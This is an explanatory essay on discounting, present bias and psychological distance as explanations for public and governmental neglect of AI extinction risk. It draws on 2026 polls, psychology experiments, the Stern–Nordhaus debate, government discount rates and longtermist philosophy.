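# Present bias, discounting and the neglect of future AI risk

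## What is discounting, and how could it lead people to neglect AI risk?

Discounting means giving a cost or a benefit less weight the later it comes. Most people, for example, would rather have 100 dollars today than in ten years. Governments discount when they compare the cost of a sea wall with the flood damage it will prevent decades from now. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the weight falls.

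People may treat dangers from artificial intelligence the same way. Some researchers think future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Philosophers call either outcome an existential catastrophe, and the chance of one an existential risk. If people give that risk less weight because it lies in the future, they may do too little about it now. Psychologists have studied how people weigh distant events, economists argue about the right discount rate for public decisions, and philosophers argue about whether a person's welfare should count for any less because it comes later.

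### Concern and priority in 2026

Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they worried about AI, but they ranked other issues above it. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Most voters who named AI as a top issue therefore did not think extinction likely.

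It is too strong to say that voters don't care about AI, because a voter who can name only two issues may care a good deal about a third. Polls that allow more answers get higher numbers. In an October poll of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The questions differ too much to treat the difference between 6 and 35 percent as a rise. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported from the same poll that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, about as many as wanted an investigation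 of the Trump administration. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

People express much more concern about AI when a poll doesn't ask them to rank it against other issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 73 percent of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But people can say yes to a pollster without giving anything up, so the ranking questions,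 where AI places low, are better evidence of what they would make sacrifices for.

Political professionals seem to read the public the same way. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93 percent expected inflation and the cost of living to be. An aide who doesn't expect AI to be a top issue for voters has little electoral reason to spend a legislator's time on it, however dangerous the aide thinks it is.

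Governments, like voters, can neglect AI risk to different degrees. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development, for fear that China would gain an advantage. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were meanwhile calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump was, by his own account, weighing one risk against another, which a person can do without discounting the future.

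Many voters believe AI is dangerous but rank the danger low. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in the magazine's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Reactions to data centers also fit this pattern. EconoTimes cites one finding that 72 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their own community, and another that 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

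However, that explanation combines two reasons an event can seem unreal, that it is years away and that nobody has seen anything like it. The 27 percent figure has no date attached, so it cannot separate the two. Polls on jobs give a hint that distance in time is only part of the reason for the neglect. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the figure at 71 percent over twenty years. Job losses are nearer than most people's idea of extinction and much easier to picture, yet at most 6 percent put AI in their top two because of jobs.

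### Steady discounting and present bias

"Discounting" covers two habits that work differently. Exponential discounting applies the same rate every year. At a discount rate of 1 percent (a yearly factor of 0.99), a loss of 100 counts as 99 if it comes in a year, about 90 in ten years and about 61 in fifty. Because each year takes off the same fraction, the relative weight of two dates doesn't change as time passes. Someone who judges today that a sacrifice in 2030 is worth making for a benefit in 2035 will, barring new information, still think so in 2030.

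Present bias breaks that consistency by giving extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond steady discounting. A simple model multiplies everything after today by a further constant, say 0.7. A loss of size x counts as x if it happens today, and as 0.7 × 0.99ᵗ × x if it happens t years from now. The 0.7 is the same for every future year, so a present-biased person can be quite patient about choices whose outcomes all lie in the future.

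Suppose a safety measure costs 10 when someone carries it out and averts an expected loss of 12 five years later. (An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) The measure looks different depending on when the person considers it:

| When the person weighs it | Cost | Averted loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead, with present bias | 6.9 | 7.9 | Worth doing |
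| On the day, with present bias | 10 | 8.0 | Not worth doing |
| A year ahead, steady discounting only | 9.9 | 11.3 | Worth doing |
| On the day, steady discounting only | 10 | 11.4 | Worth doing |

When the person plans a year ahead, the 0.7 reduces the cost and the benefit equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, but the benefit is still multiplied by 0.7. The measure no longer seems worthwhile, so the person postpones it to the following year, and at that distance it seems worthwhile again. This can repeat every year. The person never decides against the measure and, if asked each year, would sincerely support it. Without the 0.7, the person would carry it out at once.

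A bias of this size can lead people to put off even a measure that would avert a catastrophe, if they believe they can always act next year. When the choice is now or never, the bias blocks only measures with marginal benefits: even with the 0.7, a measure costing 10 is worth taking if it averts a loss of a little over 15. But suppose people can wait, and a measure costs 10 and averts a loss of 100. They value acting today at 66.6 − 10, or 56.6, and planning to act next year at 65.9 − 6.9, or 59.0. Waiting cuts the cost by almost a third because it moves the cost out of the present, but cuts the benefit by only 1 percent because the benefit was already in the future. So they wait, even though they value the benefit of acting today at nearly seven times the cost, and a year later they face the same calculation.

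The person stops putting off action when waiting would lose enough of the benefit. If the danger might arrive first, so that a year's wait loses a tenth of the protection, the plan to act next year is worth only 52.4 and the person acts today. Present bias therefore does the most harm when people believe there is still time. For AI, that belief is disputed, and someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has much less room to procrastinate than someone who expects them in the 2060s.

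### What a steady rate does to a catastrophe

Steady discounting does not produce procrastination of this kind. It can still make a catastrophe look smaller, in two ways that people often confuse.

Suppose humanity enjoys the same amount of welfare every year, and would go on doing so forever unless something killed it off. Now discount that welfare at a yearly rate ρ. (The rate here applies to welfare itself, which economists call pure time preference, and whether it should be above zero is a dispute of its own.) By the usual convention, each year's delay divides the weight by 1 + ρ, so the whole future is worth

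1/(1 + ρ) + 1/(1 + ρ)² + 1/(1 + ρ)³ + … = 1/ρ

years of welfare. That comes to 100 years' worth at 1 percent and 20 years' worth at 5 percent. Extinction after T years removes every term beyond the T-th, and those terms add up to (1/ρ) × 1/(1 + ρ)ᵀ. The loss is thus a product. The factor 1/ρ is a cap on what the whole future can be worth, and 1/(1 + ρ)ᵀ is the reduction for delay.

| Extinction comes in | Share of the future's value lost, at 1% | Share lost, at 5% | Years of welfare lost, at 1% | Years lost, at 5% |
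|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 95.1% | 78.4% | 95.1 | 15.7 |
| 10 years | 90.5% | 61.4% | 90.5 | 12.3 |
| 30 years | 74.2% | 23.1% | 74.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 years | 37.0% | 0.8% | 37.0 | 0.2 |

Discounting has only a mild effect when the danger is near. Extinction in ten years still destroys about 90 percent of the discounted value of the future at a 1 percent rate, and 61 percent at 5 percent, so the loss is not negligible at either rate. Over a century the effect is much larger, which is why the choice of rate has mattered so much for slow problems like climate change. People who apply that lesson directly to AI are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the danger is equally slow.

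Discounting future welfare at a constant rate limits how large a loss extinction can be, even if it happens tomorrow. At 5 percent a year, the weight on a year's welfare halves about every 14 years, so everything beyond the lifetimes of people now alive adds almost nothing to the total. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, then without discounting, extinction tomorrow would lose a million years of welfare. At 1 percent, the loss would count as only 100 years, a ten-thousandth as much. For extinction in ten years, raising the rate from 1 percent to 5 percent cuts the loss by a factor of about 7.4. The ten-year delay accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, and the other factor of five comes from the limit falling from 100 years of welfare to 20.

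The size of the cap depends on the assumption that welfare stays constant. If welfare grew by 1 percent a year forever, a 1 percent discount rate would exactly cancel the growth and leave no cap, while a 5 percent rate would raise the cap from 20 years' worth of welfare to about 25. Even with constant welfare and a 5 percent rate, extinction would be a large loss. Lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one in a thousand would be worth about a week of the entire world's welfare at that rate, and about five weeks at 1 percent. A government that used the higher rate would have grounds to spend less on preventing extinction than one that used the lower rate, but not to spend nothing.

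### Three claims in one

Someone who blames discounting for the neglect of AI risk usually makes three claims: that people and governments give an AI catastrophe less weight because it lies in the future, that they are wrong to do so, and that the lower weight is why they do so little about it.

Experiments and surveys can test whether people discount the danger, but not whether they are wrong to do so. That depends on the kind of discounting. The procrastinator in the example above fails by their own standards, because every year they endorse a plan and then abandon it. A finance ministry that discounts at a constant 5 percent is consistent, so a critic has to argue on ethical grounds that it gives future people too little weight.

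The causal claim can fail even if both of the others hold. A voter might think AI will probably cause extinction within ten years, and discount the future at a steady 5 percent a year. At that rate, extinction would destroy at least 61 percent of the future's discounted value. If the voter still ranks AI below grocery prices, the discount rate is not the reason. The reason might be present bias, a doubt the voter did not mention to the pollster, or a belief that nothing Congress does will make any difference.

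## Do people neglect AI risk because it seems far off?

One popular explanation is that people neglect AI risk because the danger feels far off. Psychologists call this feeling psychological distance and distinguish four kinds: distance in time, space, social connection and likelihood. "Far off" usually refers to time. If the explanation is right, people who came to expect the same catastrophe in 2030 instead of 2060, without thinking it any more likely, would worry about it more and give up more to prevent it.

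### Does distance make a danger abstract?

The best-known theory of how distance affects people's thinking is construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. It holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in detail. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the same guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. An abstract picture of an extinction scenario would still include everybody dying, because abstraction drops an event's details but keeps its main point. This weakens the common inference that abstract pictures stir less feeling and that people therefore feel little about a catastrophe in 2060.

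In an influential 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose a description of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The gap was 0.92 standard deviations, so a random member of the next-year group would outscore a random member of the tomorrow group about 74 percent of the time.

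*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 2,941 people and found an effect of d = 0.08. At that size, the 74 percent falls to about 52, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. On average, people chose 9.4 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.1 for tomorrow. Companion experiments tested the other three kinds of distance. Across all the experiments, 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions.

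| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (d) | Effect in the 2025 test (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person like or unlike themselves | No single original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A move with a 95% or a 5% chance of happening | No single original | 0.03 |

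The negative social result came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones, and people pick nicer descriptions for people similar to themselves. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was about zero.

A weak experiment is unlikely to explain these results. Participants did feel that next year was farther away than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and questionnaire scores change a lot when researchers simply tell people to think abstractly (d = 1.42). However, the questionnaire captures only one kind of abstraction, thinking about why someone does something rather than how, and a year is short next to the decades in some AI forecasts. The older evidence is also weak, because most of those studies had too few participants to measure small effects. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference on improving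 psychological research, reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory failed to replicate when repeated with 6,513 people.

Abstraction is therefore unlikely to explain why people neglect distant dangers, though people may still discount those dangers for some other reason. Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions such as locking a door. They did not measure how much people would sacrifice for the sake of the world in 2060.

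### How steeply people discount

Many other experiments show that people do give later outcomes less weight. Researchers usually offer people some money now or more money later, and measure how much more it takes to make them wait. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) pooled such experiments and found a raw average discount rate of 80 percent a year. It corrected this to 33 percent because researchers tend to leave out estimates at or below zero, which look like mistakes, while keeping the very high ones. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent.

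If people discounted an AI catastrophe at 33 percent a year, that alone would explain why they neglect the risk, because a loss ten years away would count for less than 6 percent of the same loss today. But that rate is for money, and it doesn't easily carry over to a catastrophe. Someone who is short of money this month has good reason to take a smaller sum now, however much they care about next year. Matousek and colleagues also found that people were less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the choice concerned a loss. An AI catastrophe is a loss of life and health, so it is unclear whether the right rate would be higher or lower than 33 percent.

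In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate that present bias leads people to multiply the value of all later rewards by about 0.94 for money and about 0.75 for other rewards. The second figure is close to the 0.7 that led to procrastination in the earlier example. But the factor is the same for 2030 as for 2060, so present bias can't explain why a danger would seem less pressing the further off it is.

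People also feel somewhat less for those who will suffer later. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,698 participants. In the first, people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. Readers of the 2047 version felt less distressed (d = 0.23), although they expected Mary to be in about as much pain. In a second experiment, Mary had trouble breathing, and the difference in distress was d = 0.28. The drop in empathy also reduced donations to a charity for future people compared with a similar one for people now. The drop was smaller when the researchers prompted participants to imagine the future sufferer vividly.

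These effects are small, and one result went the other way. People who had just read about a future patient agreed more strongly that future lives matter as much as present ones. Mary is also a stranger, and lower empathy for strangers in 2047 wouldn't explain why someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years would be indifferent to their own death or their family's.

Much apparent discounting for time is actually doubt about whether help will work. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 5,095 participants. In the first, people chose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a stated chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. People chose the ten more often when the chance was higher. In later experiments, how certain people felt of making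 a difference affected how much they cared about future generations, more than the reverse. This suggests that uncertainty isn't just an excuse for people who already care little about the future.

Participants also demanded more certainty before choosing the ten people when those people lived farther away, so doubt about the effect of helping doesn't fully explain participants' choices.

These choices also show that the 33 percent rate fits long periods badly. Suppose someone switches to saving the ten people a century from now once the chance of saving them reaches 75 percent. That person treats 7.5 expected lives in a hundred years as worth one life today, which implies a discount rate of about 2 percent a year. At 33 percent a year, one life today would be worth more than two trillion lives in a century, so no participant would have chosen the ten.

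### What happens when AI seems closer

The closest thing to a test of the prediction about AI is a survey experiment on jobs. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) divided 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", which could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, with an arrival date of 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group saw no date.

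UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that three forecasts with different dates, taken together, made people more concerned about technological unemployment but left their policy preferences unchanged. Nearer dates generally raised neither worry about losing jobs nor support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, which is the opposite of what psychological distance should produce. The result is also very far from what steep discounting should produce, since someone who believed the dates and discounted at 33 percent a year would weigh a job loss in 2026 about 16,000 times as heavily as one in 2060.

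But people may not have believed the dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. In that case, the groups differed in how much they trusted the forecast as well as in the date they read. The forecasts also had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear, so many in the 2026 group may never have felt that the danger was near.

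Job loss also differs from extinction in that a worker who loses a job can look for another, and may already know someone who has done so. People who are unconcerned by an earlier date for automation might still react to an earlier date for their own deaths.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked people about AI catastrophe but didn't vary when it would come. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain one of three sets of headlines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Respondents worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe raised their estimates of AI's capacity to cause it without consistently lowering their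 concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines seemed to rate the impact of present harms a little lower, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

Worrying about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about present harms. Institutions may be different, because money or staff assigned to one problem can't also go to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

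Respondents in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms to occur within the next ten years, but about equal in impact if they did occur. This suggests that respondents doubted the risks would happen, rather than discounting them for being far off. It isn't conclusive, because someone who expects extinction in 2050 would also give a low probability for the next ten years.

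People may not change their minds about policy even when a danger starts to feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policy futures. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the writer facing a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. Co-writing made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

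The effects on policy views differed much more. Compared with the expert's story, support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, while support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with people who had used the system to write about something unrelated, the rise for science funding was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Some of this difference may come from measurement, since the satellite experiment had seven policy questions and the science experiment had two. Neither risk involved AI catastrophe. The stories also made the risks both vivid and personal, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of a nearer date.

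No published experiment seems to vary the date of an AI catastrophe while holding its probability fixed. A researcher could tell all participants that extinction has, for example, a 5 percent chance of happening, give one group the date 2030 and another 2060, check that people believed both the probability and the date, and ask what they would give up to prevent it. But the date also changes who would die, since a 60-year-old who reads "2060" will probably expect to be dead by then. The comparison would be cleanest among people young enough to expect to be alive in 2060.

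### Other reasons to set the danger aside

Disbelief is a better-supported explanation for the neglect of AI risk than distance in time. It fits the low likelihood ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected. Growiec and Prettner observe that people easily dismiss a risk as speculative when it has never materialized, even though nobody would be around to record an extinction. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, connect this to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They mostly propose tests of the idea rather than report results, and the heuristic could equally make the risk seem larger to someone who has just watched a film about killer robots. Disbelief also cannot explain the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

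A person can also accept that AI is dangerous but distrust anyone who predicts when the danger will arrive. If Menon and Zhang are right about why the 2060 forecast worried people most, an earlier date makes a warning both more urgent and less believable, and the two effects may cancel out. They didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so this is a guess, but it would explain their results without discounting.

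People may also neglect AI risk because they can't connect extinction to their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation, think this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because they have no personal experience to compare extinction with. But the ranking would be the same if people simply didn't believe that AI could cause extinction.

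Nuclear war is a difficult case for them because it was also an unprecedented threat, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, people would still have nothing to compare an AI catastrophe to, even if campaigners said it would come decades sooner.

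People may also fail to register how much larger extinction is than other harms. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated its impact about the same as that of present harms, though a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to show a difference. Coleman and DeSteno asked people whether they would rather treat three patients now or 300 patients in fifty years, and on average they leaned toward the three. Steady discounting at 5 percent a year doesn't explain this preference, because the 300 future patients would still count as 26 present ones. The rate would have to be nearly 10 percent to make the options equal. Some participants may have doubted that the future patients would still need the help, but others may have paid little attention to the number of patients.

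One person's concern also changes very little. Suppose a campaign could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and one more supporter raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million. Joining it lowers the supporter's chance of dying by one in a hundred million. Few people would give up their evenings for that out of self-interest, even if the catastrophe were due next year. This explains inaction better than it explains poll answers, since naming AI as a top issue takes no effort. But people have little reason to study a danger they can't affect, and a voter who has never thought much about AI will probably name grocery prices.

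## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

One voter can do almost nothing about a danger to everyone, but a government can do much more, so it has to decide how much weight to give harms years or centuries away. Economists have a standard formula for this, but they designed it to value future consumption, and only part of it applies to human extinction.

### The Ramsey formula

The formula goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who worked out in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. It gives the social discount rate, r, the rate at which a society reduces the value of future consumption:

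r = ρ + ηg

The growth adjustment, ηg, accounts for richer people gaining less from an extra dollar. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year (g = 2%), people will be twice as rich in 35 years. When η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and when η is 2, a quarter as much. The adjustment depends on how rich people are, not on when they live, so an extra dollar for a rich person today also counts for less.

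Pure time preference, ρ, discounts welfare itself merely because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination, but he may have been less certain than that suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* quotes another passage in which he wrote that he saw time in perspective, as he did space, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing".

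### Stern and Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for deep and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on climate change, thought the cuts should start small and grow. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
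| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Growth adjustment (ηg) | 1 × 1.3% = 1.3% | 2 × 2% = 4% |
| Social discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight of lost consumption in 100 years, using r | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Weight of lost welfare in 100 years, using ρ alone | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Weight of lost welfare in 10 years, using ρ alone | 0.99 | 0.86 |

With yearly compounding, a loss of consumption a century from now counts about fifty times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and the growth adjustment accounts for the rest.

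Stern saw no ethical reason to count people's welfare for less because they live later, and his 0.1 percent only allows for the chance that humanity dies out first. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what people earn on their investments and how much they save. At 5.5 percent, a million dollars invested today grows to about 211 million in a century. Suppose a climate project costs a million dollars and prevents 10 million dollars of damage in a hundred years. At Stern's overall discount rate, the project is worth funding because the 10 million counts as about 2.5 million today. But people a century from now would be far better off if the million were invested at 5.5 percent instead.

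The argument for investing money for future people instead of spending it on their protection is good if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a century. If nobody does, future people get neither the money nor the protection. Market rates also come from living people deciding what to do with their own money, and people who aren't born yet have no say in them. For extinction the argument fails, because a fund of any size is useless when nobody is left to spend it. The return on capital still bears on when to pay for prevention, because money invested now could buy more safety research in twenty years, provided no catastrophe happens first.

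Nordhaus's growth adjustment also has awkward implications for the present. He described η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations, and Stern and Taylor replied that anyone so averse to inequality should want huge transfers from rich to poor today. At η = 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone with a fifth of the income, so a transfer to that person would be worthwhile even if up to 96 percent of the money were lost along the way. Stern and Taylor used η = 3, at which more than 99 percent could be lost.

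Low discount rates also have critics. In *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe*, James compares two income streams that each pay a dollar a year forever. One starts in 200 years and the other in 25, about when a worker might retire. The distant stream, discounted at Stern's 1.4 percent, is worth more than the nearer one discounted at the 6 percent James considers sensible for individuals. James calls the weight this puts on people two centuries away "ludicrous". But the result depends on using a different rate for each stream, since at any single positive rate the income that starts sooner is worth more. The comparison shows that a government using 1.4 percent would overrule the way its citizens plan their own lives, which Stern would accept.

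### The rates governments use

Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury would lower Britain's official discount rate as part of a plan to raise investment. By early November the government had cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, according to the University of York (2026), where one of the leaders of the review behind the change works.

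The old rate of 3.5 percent was the sum of 0.5 percent for ρ, 2 percent for growth (with η at 1) and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) proposed a basic rate of 2 percent, plus 1 percent for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. Freeman and Groom expected slower growth than before but also raised η, and the two changes nearly cancel out. Most of the fall in the basic rate comes from a new deduction of half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, which give a society reason to save more. They left ρ at 0.5 percent, so the lower rate doesn't reflect a new view of what people today owe future generations.

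They also recommended a rate of 1.5 percent for projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as preparing for pandemics, and lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away. On their schedule for ordinary projects, a loss a century from now would count for about 8 percent as much as the same loss today, between Stern's figure and Nordhaus's. Beyond 125 years, they would drop preset rates and have officials analyze the effects on welfare directly. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

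The United States has gone back to higher discount rates. The White House budget office lowered its default rate to 2 percent in 2023, but rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 guidance tells agencies to use 3 and 7 percent.

None of these headline rates is suitable for counting lives. The British guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed set a separate rate of 1.5 percent for health. It left out the growth adjustment because a healthy year is not worth less to someone richer. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money and discount it like everything else, which gives almost the same result if the money value of health rises by about 2 percent a year.

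The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to extinction in *The Precipice* (2020). The growth adjustment reflects the fact that an extra dollar does less for richer people. But extinction would take people's lives, not just their money, and richer people may have more to lose. Ord therefore sets the adjustment to zero, which leaves only ρ. Stern's and Nordhaus's weights for a loss in a century then differ by a factor of four instead of fifty, and their weights for a loss in ten years hardly differ. They would still disagree about the size of the loss, because a constant ρ caps the value of the whole future at 1,000 years of present welfare for Stern and 67 for Nordhaus.

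### The longtermist argument

Longtermists think that effects on the long-run future deserve great moral weight. On the strong version of the view, those effects often matter more than anything else about an action. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend the strong version. Applied to extinction, the argument needs four premises:

- The future could contain an enormous number of people.
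- Their welfare matters as much as anyone's, whenever they live.
- Some actions today will predictably change the far future.
- It is a great loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.

The number of future people could be very large even on cautious assumptions. Greaves and colleagues give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of surviving for the billion years that Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 10,000 for everyone alive today. Some opponents of pure time preference focus on a shorter period. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) report in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks humanity is likely enough to die out that the next few thousand years should get most of the attention.

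One objection is that nobody can foresee what today's choices will do over centuries. Greaves and colleagues accept this for most choices, but they point out that some outcomes last. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is permanent in the same way, so making it less likely changes the far future in a predictable direction. This reply works better for extinction than for, say, school reform, although averting one extinction threat adds little time if another danger soon follows.

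In his influential *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilization might go on for a billion years. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

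Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applied similar reasoning to technological progress. If people will one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay prevents an immense number of lives, which seems to be a reason to hurry. Preventing extinction matters far more, however, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A year's delay loses less than a billionth of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

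That conclusion depends heavily on ρ. At a constant ρ of 0.5 percent, the British figure, delaying the whole future by two years reduces its value by about 1 percent, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about two years. Anyone weighing a pause in AI development against the benefits it would postpone therefore needs to know which ρ they are using, even if they expect the danger to arrive soon.

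Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the arguments for a positive ρ support only a small rate, too low to threaten longtermism. But even a small rate threatens strong longtermism if it stays constant forever. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a 20-billion-dollar asteroid defense would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. With 100 trillion expected people, the defense would cost 400 dollars per life saved. At a constant ρ of 0.5 percent, those 100 trillion lives count for at most as much as 20 billion, and the price rises to about 2 million dollars per life. The defense would still be good value by the US government's standard of roughly 10 million dollars per life, but it would be far less cost-effective than the best health charities, which Greaves and colleagues credit with saving about four lives for 10,000 pounds.

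### Does the date itself matter?

Parfit compared discounting over time with discounting over space. Nobody thinks a death matters some percentage less for each yard of distance, and he saw no better reason to discount it for each year of delay. *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), which he wrote with Cowen, examines the usual reasons for caring less about later effects, such as that they are less certain and that later people may be richer. It argues that where such a reason applies, officials should take it into account directly, because its strength doesn't grow at a fixed rate with time. If a nuclear waste dump is certain to leak in 500 years, the danger isn't made small by the unreliability of most other predictions about that century.

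Parfit and Cowen also showed that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death now outweighs more than a billion deaths in 500 years (about 39 billion). This is a decisive case against 5 percent, but at 0.5 percent one death now outweighs only about 12. Greaves and colleagues ask whether it is better to save one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, and they think the answer is clearly two. Someone with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent would have to save the one, but anyone with a ρ below about 0.8 percent would save the two. A person can therefore share their intuition and still discount welfare a little.

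Defenders of a positive ρ often appeal to special obligations. Parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger, and perhaps a generation may care more about people close to it. Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that Stern did not consider this tradition in ethics, which goes back to David Hume. An obvious objection is that most people in 2100 will be strangers to anyone now alive, and so are most people today. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher whose argument Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, answers that everyone born into the next generation is the child of somebody in this one, so future people are all closer or more distant descendants of the present generation taken together, and none are strangers to it.

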